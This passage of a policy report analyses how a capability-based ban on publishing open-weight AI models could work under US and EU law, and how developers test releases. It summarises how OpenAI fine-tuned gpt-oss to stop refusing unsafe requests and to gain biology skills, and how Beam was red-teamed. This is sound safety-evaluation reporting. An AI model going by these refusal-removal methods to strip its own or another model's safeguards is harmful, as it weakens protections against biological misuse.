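|---|---|---|---|
| Company answering customers' questions | Usually good enough | Works, possibly at a higher price | Little |
| Law firm with confidential files | Good enough for simpler tasks | Unusable for files that may not leave the firm | The best analysis of those files |
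| Security team under attack | Might miss things a stronger model would find | Works if the host has approved the team in advance | The ability to keep all attack data in-house |
| Safety researcher outside the companies | Good enough for developing many methods | Works if the developer allows access to the weights | Independence from the developer |
| University virologist | May know too little | Works if the host can verify the university | Freedom to work without the host's approval |
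| College with unreliable internet | Works offline if the college has the hardware | Often unavailable | Expert help when the connection fails |

Most of the biotechnology tutor's students would lose little under a ban, because the company could keep offering the tutor for free on its website. The doctoral student with the failing cell cultures might have to wait until her university confirmed her identity. A college with poor internet could use a smaller or filtered version, which would teach the basics well but give less help with unusual problems.

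Serious students outside recognised institutions would be the hardest people to help. For example, someone might be teaching herself virology in a country where the model's host does not operate. Open weights are especially valuable to her because she needs nobody's permission to use them. A vetting scheme strict enough to keep out an attacker who claimed to be a student would probably keep her out too.

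## What does the law allow, and how could a ban be enforced?

As of December 2026, neither US federal law nor EU law prohibits a developer from publishing a model's weights simply because the model crosses a capability threshold. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. No US statute gives the government that power, and in June it used export controls as a makeshift substitute. Congress could pass a ban, but it would have to apply before a developer uploads the weights, and developers would probably challenge it in court as a restriction on speech.

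### Federal policy in the United States

In 2024, the NTIA advised monitoring open weights rather than restricting them, but it left room for restrictions later. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* laid out a process in which the government would evaluate the evidence and then act on what it found. The agency was judging the models of 2024, before OpenAI and Anthropic began treating their own models as over their lower thresholds for biological risk.

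In August 2026 the White House showed companies the framework for its voluntary review of frontier models. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would learn the details. *Scoop* (Axios, 2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reported that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

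If that account is right, the framework exempts both Chinese open-weight models and American ones such as Reflection's Beam, because the exemption depends on how a developer releases a model, not where the developer is based. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after their release. Officials were separately negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models.

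The biotechnology tutor is a closed model until its developer uploads the weights, so the developer might be able to submit it for review. But nothing would require the developer to submit it or to act on the result.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must publish a report on such a model when it deploys it. The law defines deploying a model as making it available for other people to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing its weights. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also write and follow a safety framework and summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks.

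No California official can block a release under this law. If a large developer's own framework promised never to publish the weights of such a model, the developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking that promise. A developer that had made no such promise could publish an honest report on the model's dangers and release the weights the same day. The rules on protecting weights from theft wouldn't prevent this, because they cover only unreleased weights.

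New York came closer to a restriction. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments dropped that prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains a federal bill that would override parts of all three laws. It describes the laws as closely related and lists their common subjects as transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. California's rules would not apply to the tutor's developer, because it used 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold.

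### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU AI Act gives open-source models a limited exemption. A developer qualifies if it publishes the weights, along with information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. A restrictive licence like the one for Meta's Llama models would probably disqualify a model. Developers that qualify don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and business customers, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

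The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate a model that took fewer as posing it. The developer of such a model has to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, whether or not it publishes the weights. A developer outside the EU also has to appoint a representative there. The tutor would therefore be exempt at first, but the Commission could change that if it judged the tutor equivalent to the most advanced models.

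Since August 2026 the Commission has also had enforcement powers over these models. It can evaluate a model itself and, if it finds serious grounds for concern, require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

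The EU AI Act's rules on systemic-risk models are the closest thing in force to a capability-based restriction, but they don't require a developer to get the Commission's permission before publishing a model. The developer only has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model meets the systemic-risk condition or will meet it. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially important for planned open-source releases because it is harder to make a developer comply after release. The Commission could use the notice to intervene before the model is uploaded. If it acted too late, it could still have the file removed from European websites, but a recall would do little about copies people had already saved.

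The Act also contains no test developers can use to decide when weights are too dangerous to publish. Özcan and colleagues compared the rules in the EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly.

### Bills before Congress

Three proposals would give the US government more power over releases. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July. It has three sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The Senate majority leader, John Thune, and senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on a separate draft, according to a Reuters report described by Stan (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have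 proposed the strictest bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*).

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Effect on open weights | Status after the November 2026 elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 training operations; an order to stop a model also requires an imminent catastrophic risk | The commerce secretary, with later review by a federal court | Publication counts as deployment, and an order could stop it | In committee; one of its two lead authors is rewriting it |
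| Senate draft | The most advanced capabilities, and a finding that the model is unsafe | The government, though the developer could sue | The government could block a release; no separate rule for weights reported | No text published by mid-September; its Republican negotiators lose their majority in January |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Dangerous capabilities, or technical requirements for advanced models | A new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence | Distribution would need the department's authorisation | Introduced in September and sent to committee |

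None of these had become law by December, and any still pending when the current Congress ends in early January will expire. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. The Democrats then won both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, may go ahead without him. Her revised version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, while the July text would also override stricter state rules on the subjects it covers.

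The July text of the FRONTIER Act lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a change that may require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that had hosted a model for a year and then decided to publish its weights might therefore have to publish a second report on the model's capabilities and risks. As in California, the report alone would not prevent the developer from releasing the weights.

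The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. "Imminent" means present or impending, and the levels of harm that count as catastrophic are the same as in Anthropic's draft bill. An order could apply to particular "means or channels of access", so the secretary could forbid a company to offer a model for download but still let it run the same model as a service, as a capability-based restriction does.

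Unlike Anthropic's draft bill, this one would let the secretary act without asking a judge first. A first order would take effect when the developer received it and could last 45 days. The secretary could issue it without warning if the danger was too close to give one. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. That time limit suits a hosted model, because the developer might add a filter before the order expires. If nobody knows how to make a model's released weights safe, the secretary might have to argue every three months that a catastrophe was still impending.

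The bill would not apply to the tutor, which used far less computation than the bill's thresholds require. The official in charge of the thresholds could raise them but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the rules to models like the tutor.

For larger models, the bill is also unclear about how it applies when a substitute is already online. It excludes risks from information that people can find in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", which would include a textbook but not another AI tutor. However, the same definition covers weapons assistance only if it "is not publicly available", and a developer could argue that a rival's downloadable tutor had already made the assistance public. A court might have to decide which phrase takes priority.

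### The developer, before the upload

A ban is easiest to enforce against developers before they publish a model's weights. Very few organisations can train a frontier model, and those that can have offices, bank accounts and well-known employees. They also control every legitimate copy of the weights until they publish them. A regulator could require each developer to submit test results and wait for a decision before publishing.

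The proposed penalties are large enough to matter even to rich companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, breaking an emergency order could cost up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted separately, and a person who did it wilfully could go to prison for ten years. The Sanders bill would allow up to 20 years in prison for some offenders. These penalties would be a much weaker deterrent to an employee who leaked the weights anonymously, and no deterrent to a foreign developer with no staff or business in the country.

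Once a model's weights are published, an order to the developer does little beyond stopping it from releasing improved versions. Suppose the tutor's company receives an order a few hours after uploading the weights. It deletes the file and asks everyone who downloaded it to do the same. If 1,000 people have the weights and 99% of them cooperate, ten people still have copies, and any of them can post the file somewhere else.

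The FRONTIER Act would address part of this problem. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, an emergency order would extend to any model made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the original, and to later models trained substantially on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew about the order and acted with them. If a student had downloaded such a model earlier and posted her own version a month later, the order would cover her version but probably wouldn't bind her, because she acted alone.

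### Hosting sites, cloud providers and business users

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a ban could still work after a model's weights are published, because most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. American law can reach those companies. Outlawed models would go underground, as other illegal material does, and fewer people would use them.

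Congress has made intermediaries responsible for enforcing a ban before. In 2024 it required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. App stores and hosting companies faced fines if they kept distributing the app, but people were not punished for using it. A law on dangerous weights could work similarly, with a public list of forbidden models and a deadline for removing them.

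Websites could automatically find exact copies of banned models by comparing each file's digital fingerprint with a list of the banned models' fingerprints. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and users routinely compress or fine-tune models before sharing them. Websites could also compare samples of the weights, which would catch lightly altered copies, but a heavily retrained model would be harder to identify.

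Attackers also don't need a well-known website to get a model's weights. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted them as a torrent, a way of sharing files directly between users' computers. No company hosted all the copies, so none could take them all down. A takedown rule would stop casual searchers, but a patient person would probably find a torrent.

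Cloud providers could catch some of the people who run a banned model, if those people can't run it at home. A provider that offers a ready-made model knows which one it is selling, so a ban on offering it would be simple to enforce. But when a customer rents bare chips and installs their own software, the provider may not know which model is running. To enforce a ban there, the law would have to make providers check their customers' identities or inspect what they run. Inspection would expose the confidential work of hospitals and law firms, and a customer could avoid inspection by using a provider abroad.

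The US government already regulates some of this market. Lau and colleagues report that on November 16 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese AI developers rent restricted chips through overseas data centres. That rule covers who may use powerful hardware, which is easier to check than what they run on it. A ban on running a particular model would require providers to know much more about their customers.

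Business users are the easiest to police after a model's weights are published, but policing them does the least to prevent an attack. Companies have auditors and contracts, and most would quickly stop using a banned model. An Atlantic Council essay points out that the government has wide freedom to refuse particular AI products in its own purchasing, but that this does not stop private companies from running public weights.

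### Export rules and published material

A president could try to use existing export controls without waiting for Congress. The Commerce Department did this in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person used Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The order was a private letter, and as National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes, it never appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules.

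Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes the two grounds the letter gave. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

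The main legal doubt about the letter is whether foreign use of a hosted model counts as an export, since the weights stay on American computers and only the answers cross the border. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says policymakers are struggling to define an export in such cases. The question is easier for downloadable weights, because a person in another country who downloads the tutor receives the file. The department has also treated weights as a controlled item before, when the Biden administration imposed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025.

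But that rule did not cover published weights. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, the department began to rescind it in May 2025 and told officials not to enforce it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, confirmed in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Trump administration is not enforcing the old controls on models.

Published weights were exempt because the export regulations don't apply to most software or technology that someone has made available to the public without limits on passing it on. Posting it on a public website is enough to qualify. The department could try to control the tutor's weights on Thursday, while they are still a private file, but it has no authority over them once they are uploaded on Friday.

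The company could argue that the upload is publication, so it never needs a licence. The department could reply that the file is still unpublished when the company sends it. The exclusion is the department's own rule, so the department could avoid this argument by amending the regulations. It has made exceptions before. It kept control of some encryption software that was already public, and since 2020 it has controlled certain files for 3D-printing guns even when they are on the internet. It could write a similar exception for weights above a capability threshold.

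In practice, such an exception would ban publication, because a company can't post a file on the open internet for Americans only. Anthropic could not separate even its own registered customers by nationality at short notice. Just Security objects that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a model, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. An American planning an attack could still receive the weights lawfully.

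Export rules are even less useful against models that come from abroad. Uren (2026) thought in July that the Trump administration was certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List (*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Americans need a licence to send controlled goods or technology to a listed company, but the list doesn't by itself stop them from downloading what the company has already published. An American firm that gave the company technical help with its model could still break the rules. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only if governments apply them at the right points in the chain.

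The FRONTIER Act would limit the use of export controls by making its emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a developer's frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The department might still be able to use export controls on other grounds, such as the danger that a foreign intelligence service would get the model.

### Emergency powers and informational materials

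The president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows him to block transactions with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. Sanctions are usually based on this law. It would be the natural choice for stopping Americans from downloading Kimi K3 without a new act of Congress.

Under a limit that Congress added in 1988 and later broadened, the president may not use the law to regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. The law's examples include publications, films, artworks and CD-ROMs. The section of the 2018 export law that the Commerce Department cited against Anthropic has a matching exception.

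In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this limit to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, because its users exchange videos and other informational materials. Moonshot's American users could similarly argue that weights are informational materials, since they are a file of numbers that anyone can copy and that holds a great deal of information. The government could answer that people use weights to operate a machine rather than read them like a book. It might also point out that the limit doesn't protect some material controlled to prevent the spread of weapons, though that would help only if the model were of real use in making weapons.

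No court has settled whether model weights count as informational materials. Congress could avoid the question by passing a new law, because the exemption for such materials limits only the president's emergency powers. Congress took this route with TikTok, passing its own law in 2024 after judges blocked the executive orders. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025.

### Are weights protected speech?

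Even an act of Congress has to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The main precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export strong encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued, arguing that the source code expressed his ideas and that the government could not make him ask permission first.

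In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges agreed with him. They found that programmers use source code to communicate ideas about programming, and that the licensing scheme gave officials too much power to suppress it. Supporters of open weights compare a ban to this scheme. But the panel limited its ruling to source code, and the full court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules before the court ruled again. The panel's ruling therefore isn't binding, although another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

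A cryptographer could learn how Bernstein's method worked by reading his code, but nobody can learn virology by reading the billions of numbers that make up the tutor's weights. Rozenshtein (2024) makes this distinction in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, arguing that weights function mainly as instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of the legal risks of licensing AI models, also predicts that courts will protect the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

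An essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that a language model has a claim to protection as "pure speech" because it is made from human expression and is a model of expressive activity. The essay concedes that this is contestable. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a chatbot's answers are not messages from one person to another, since its developers may disagree with them or never have thought about the subject. But it accepts that some laws on weights could violate the First Amendment.

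The case against protecting model weights as speech seems stronger for a large commercial model than for a small one that a researcher publishes with a paper. The researcher is communicating with colleagues, who can examine the weights and check her claims. A judge might protect her release and still treat a company's product as a machine. A broad ban on open weights would affect many researchers like her, while a ban with a high capability threshold would affect few, so the narrower rule should be easier to defend.

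How much this matters depends on the standard that a court applies:

- If weights are not speech, the government needs only a reasonable basis for the ban, and preventing mass deaths easily qualifies.
- If the ban concerns what weights do and only incidentally affects speech, the government has to show that it serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.
- If weights are fully protected and the ban targets their content, the government has to show that no less restrictive measure would work.

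Under the last of these standards, a developer could use much of the disputed evidence against a ban. It could point to the 2025 laboratory trial, in which novices with AI models did no better at completing the core tasks. It could also ask why the government had not allowed a filtered version, or what a ban achieves when an equally capable Chinese model is online. The government would have a much better answer if its own uplift trial had shown that the tutor helped novices far more than anything they could already download. A threshold based on test scores alone would be harder to justify.

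The procedure also matters, because courts are especially suspicious of rules that require people to get permission before they speak. In 1965 the Supreme Court decided that a state board could review films before their release only if a court ruled promptly and the board had the burden of proving that a film was unprotected. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme.

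By that standard, the FRONTIER Act has a weakness. A developer could ask the Commerce Department for a hearing on an emergency order, and the department would have to justify the order and decide within 30 days. But while the first order lasted, up to 45 days, the developer could go to court only to argue that the law itself was unconstitutional, not to have a judge examine the evidence against its model. Lawmakers could fix this by allowing a quick court hearing while the weights stayed offline.

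## How would developers have to change the way they release models?

Some developers already test for dangerous capabilities before they publish a model's weights, and OpenAI has trained a model for misuse to find out how dangerous it could become. A capability-based restriction would make such tests compulsory and take the final decision about release away from the developer. It could also change the standard for release. Reflection, for example, mainly considers how much a model adds to what people can already download, whereas a fixed threshold would apply even if the model added nothing.

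### What developers already promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The policies share some elements, such as capability thresholds at which a model would need new protections.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* bars the company from deploying a model at its High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. OpenAI can do this for a hosted model with filters and account checks. Those protections don't come with downloaded weights, so OpenAI would find it very hard to publish a High model without breaking its own policy. The policy works much like a capability-based restriction, except that OpenAI interprets it and can rewrite it.

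### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach a High capability level in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

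Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how they built the most dangerous version they could. They imagined a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. For biology, they took these steps:

1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. Its general ability stayed about the same.
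2. They trained it to search the web while it worked, because browsing had raised earlier models' scores on biological tests.
3. They trained it on biology problems, including laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted mistakes for it to find.
4. They compared it with OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below High, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

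The altered model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge and did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

One result shows why testers should alter a model before they judge it. On a set of questions about planning a biological attack, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored higher than the experts.

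On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model scored at or near the level of unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models for misuse, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become. The extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, and no version of it could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

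OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High even after robust fine-tuning. The results contributed to the decision to publish the model.

This is stronger evidence than a test of the ordinary model would have been, but it doesn't establish the worst that anyone could do with gpt-oss. The researchers acknowledge that their training data was limited and their software tools were simple. They also did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Because the weights are published, an attacker can still try better data, better tools and training on such documents.

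### How Reflection assessed Beam

Reflection, founded in 2024 by two former DeepMind researchers (CNA, *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*), announced its first open-weight model, Beam, on October 5, 2026. It first gave access to selected users from a waiting list while it finished testing, then released the weights on October 16 (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*).

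Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) reported that Reflection planned to publish its safety results alongside the weights. The technical report came out on November 5, almost three weeks after the weights, so outsiders could check the full evidence only once the release could not be reversed. Under a capability-based restriction, a regulator would need that evidence before the release.

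The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a small uplift study. Ten people without a science education used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Each had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus with only the model's help. Nobody did any laboratory work. An expert marked the plans against 14 requirements for 80% of the score, and the other 20% depended on how far each plan got through the necessary stages.

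The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but the median in both groups was zero. Reflection saw a slight safety advantage for Beam, although the difference was not statistically significant. It concluded that neither model offers material biological uplift to novices.

That conclusion goes further than the study supports. No group worked without a model, so the researchers could not measure how much either model helped beyond what a search engine offers. The low scores suggest that most novices would not get far in five hours. But one Kimi user scored 56, and the danger to the public may come from the rare person who does well.

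Reflection concluded that Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability is "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". It based this on its knowledge tests, the model's refusals, the uplift study and an outside evaluation, and considered the practical barriers to an attack. The comparison with other models is fairly convincing, since Beam's virology and pathogen scores were close to those of its strongest rivals. However, those rivals also beat the median expert on the pathogen test, so Beam could add almost nothing to the capability they already provide and still be dangerous.

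Unlike OpenAI, Reflection does not report biological tests of a version of its model fine-tuned for misuse. Outside contractors spent 1,500 hours trying to get harmful answers from Beam and versions used in its development. The security company Gray Swan also ran an automated attacker, which succeeded in fewer than half of its biological and chemical scenarios. These results are informative about what people can get from Beam as published, but much less so about what they could get by fine-tuning it.

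Reflection's policy is to release models openly by default, but it could withhold a model whose severe risks would be irreversible after release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rachel Appleton Brings Experience in AI Transparency to an Open-Model Developer* (2026). Reflection already limits early access to Laser, its tool for testing cyber defences, to vetted organisations. It is training a larger open-weight model and has begun setting up laboratory trials for more capable models.

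### Who has held weights back?

Meta has changed its policy twice since it pioneered large open-weight models with its Llama series. In February 2025, Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* introduced a framework for weighing risks before a release. Meta then released the weights of Llama 4 without a public assessment against that framework. As Özcan and colleagues point out, the framework did not commit Meta to publishing one.

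Llama 4's poor reception then forced Meta to turn to closed models, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. In August 2026, Meta published the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the company's most advanced model at the time. He also said Meta's independent directors would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models. They would not necessarily decide on each release.

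So Meta's turn to closed models seems to have had commercial causes. Other developers also have reasons besides safety to keep their models closed. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* argues that the leading laboratories keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation.

Some developers have delayed releasing model weights because of safety concerns. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive text. It released smaller versions first and the full model that November. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed gpt-oss for more safety tests, and in August 2026 Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks. All of these models eventually came out, but a ban would require developers to keep withholding the weights of models above the threshold.

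### Many small steps

In August 2025, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models then available. Fourteen months later, Reflection compared Beam with a set of models that included gpt-oss, and the next developer can compare its model with Beam. Each company can honestly report that its model added little, even as these small additions accumulate.

Suppose novices score 20 points for their plans with a search engine, and each new open-weight model raises the best score by 10%. A rule that allows any increase of up to 10% over the best existing model would allow all of them. After eight releases, novices would score almost 43, more than twice their score with the search engine. A rule that always used the search engine as the baseline, and banned any model that doubled that score, would have blocked the eighth release.

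Small trials make the problem worse, because they can't reliably detect a 10% improvement. If regulators accepted "no significant difference" as proof of no added risk, developers could release models with larger improvements and still pass. A single careless release would also raise the baseline for all later developers.

Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could reach High or even Critical without any clear jump. They recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

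Developers can reply that blocking Beam would have deprived legitimate users of a model and done little to slow an attacker, because other models would still have been available. If a regulator had blocked it, anyone who wanted help with pathogens could have downloaded GLM-5.2, which did almost as well on the pathogen test. That person might also have met fewer refusals, since Beam refused 62.9% of the most dangerous requests in BioTIER, more than every other model tested except Muse Glimmer.

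This argument is good for a single release but works less well as a general rule, because every developer can use it. Reflection can cite GLM-5.2 to justify releasing Beam, and Z.ai can then cite Beam to justify releasing its next model. Two models with similar test scores can also differ in how dangerous they are, because one might be easier to fine-tune, make fewer things up or cost less to run. Reflection estimates that Beam needs three to four times less computation than many models of its class, which would help attackers with little money as well as startups.

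A law could combine the two standards by setting a fixed threshold and exempting a model if an equally dangerous one is already online. Developers bound by the law could then release a model above the threshold only after a foreign competitor had released an equally dangerous one. This would avoid blocking releases pointlessly, although total risk could still rise with every foreign release. The tester would also have to alter both models for misuse before comparing them.

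### Alternatives to publishing at once

A developer that could not publish a model immediately would still have several ways to offer it:

| Alternative | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Most everyday uses, and the host's power to refuse, repair and withdraw | Offline use, full privacy and independence from the host |
| Vetted access for researchers | Outside study of the weights | Access for people without a recognised institution |
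| Early access for defenders | Time to find flaws or prepare defences | Public access in the meantime |
| Delayed release | Open use in the end, and time for better tests | Access while the model is new |
| A smaller open-weight model | Private use on cheap hardware | The best performance |
| A version without hazardous knowledge | Most uses outside the filtered subjects | Some ordinary biology |

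A company could combine these approaches by hosting the full model for the public, letting researchers study its weights, and publishing a smaller version for everyone else.

Vetted access is safest if researchers work on the developer's secure computers, because copies of the model sent to researchers can leak, as Meta's first LLaMA model did. But researchers may then have to use the developer's tools and work on its schedule.

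Delaying a release helps only if something changes before the delay ends, because a model that can coach a novice through making a virus this year will still be able to do so in two years. Defenders might finish their preparations, or a trial might show that the model is less dangerous than it seemed.

The Manhattan Institute proposes making later releases predictable by requiring leading laboratories to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a regular schedule, once those versions pass independent risk evaluations. In return, the laboratories would get protection from antitrust law, which they want so that they can cooperate against security threats. Users could plan around the schedule, but a version that failed its evaluation would still be delayed.

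A smaller model may still exceed the threshold. Meta made Muse Glimmer by distilling Muse Spark 1.2, according to Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC*. Glimmer has 30 billion weights and can run on a laptop, but a threshold set at the median expert's score on the pathogen test would block it.

Light filtering may not be enough either. OpenAI filtered hazardous documents out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology datasets OpenAI had not halved. A developer that relied on a filtered version to stay below the threshold would probably have to remove much more data.

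### The biotechnology tutor's release

Suppose the law bans publishing a model if novices who use it score at least twice as high as novices who use a search engine, even if this happens only after a skilled attacker has altered the model. The company with the biotechnology tutor finishes training in January and hopes to publish in June.

The company first tests the tutor on a short set of virology questions. The tutor scores far above the experts, so it needs a full review. Meanwhile, the company keeps the weights private and offers the tutor to students on its website, with filters and monitoring.

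In February the company gives the weights of its tutoring model to an official tester, who removes the model's refusals, fine-tunes it on laboratory manuals and connects it to a search engine. The tester now has a more dangerous model than the company meant to publish, and has to guard it against theft. OpenAI kept its altered versions of gpt-oss private for the same reason.

The uplift trial ends in April. Novices average 20 points with a search engine and 42 with the altered tutor, so the tutor has crossed the threshold. The company objects that novices score 38 with the best existing open-weight model, altered in the same way. Compared with that model, the tutor raises scores by only about a tenth, which a company using Reflection's approach might well call immaterial.

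If the threshold is fixed, the regulator rejects the objection and refuses publication. If the law exempts models with equally dangerous substitutes, the regulator has to decide whether 38 is close enough to 42 to count as equally dangerous. The trial's margin of error might be larger than the difference between the two numbers.

If the regulator refuses, the company could keep the full tutor on its website and give verified virologists more detailed answers. It could also train a filtered version for publication. In its own trial, that version raises novices' scores by only half, so the regulator approves it and the company publishes the weights in September.

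Developers would have to release the version that the tester examined. OpenAI tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, and Reflection's uplift study used a pre-launch version of Beam. A law would need to specify how much a developer may change a model between the test and the release.

The regulator could reverse the refusal later, for example if a laboratory trial found that good plans rarely led to working experiments. But if someone discovered a cheap way in October to restore the missing knowledge, withdrawing the approval would not remove the filtered tutor from the thousands of computers that already had it.

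### Small laboratories, fine-tuners and hosting sites

Most small laboratories might only have to run a short set of questions and file the results. A laboratory that built a strong biology model would face much higher costs. Even a planning trial, which costs less than a trial in a wet lab, requires participants, experts and time. A large company could afford to wait several months for a decision, but a startup might run out of money.

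If developers ran their own tests, the results would also depend on their skill. OpenAI tested gpt-oss by using its best training methods to make it dangerous. A small laboratory with less skill would probably produce a weaker altered version and get a more reassuring result. A public tester could put the same effort into every model and spare small developers some of the cost.

More small developers may need these tests as models improve. Wallace and colleagues think even small-scale open models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

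People could keep fine-tuning published models below the threshold, and would not necessarily need a new review each time. For example, OpenAI later fine-tuned gpt-oss to make gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that classify text according to a written policy. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* explains that the company relied on its earlier worst-case tests because it added no biological or cybersecurity data.

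A law could adopt the same principle. A hospital could fine-tune an approved model on appointment letters and share the result without another test. Even if the training accidentally weakened the model's refusals, the original tester would already have assumed that an attacker could remove them. But a university that trained the model on its virology manuals might need a review before posting the new weights. So might a company that trained an approved model much further, the way Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 to make GLM-5.3.

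Fine-tuners could no longer download new models above the threshold. A host could let them fine-tune such a model through its service, but they would have to share their training data with the host and could not download the finished model.

Hosting sites would have to check that a model had approval before offering it. This would be simple for a launch like Beam's, which had more than 40 partners, including Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. The partners know who made the model and could wait for the regulator's decision.

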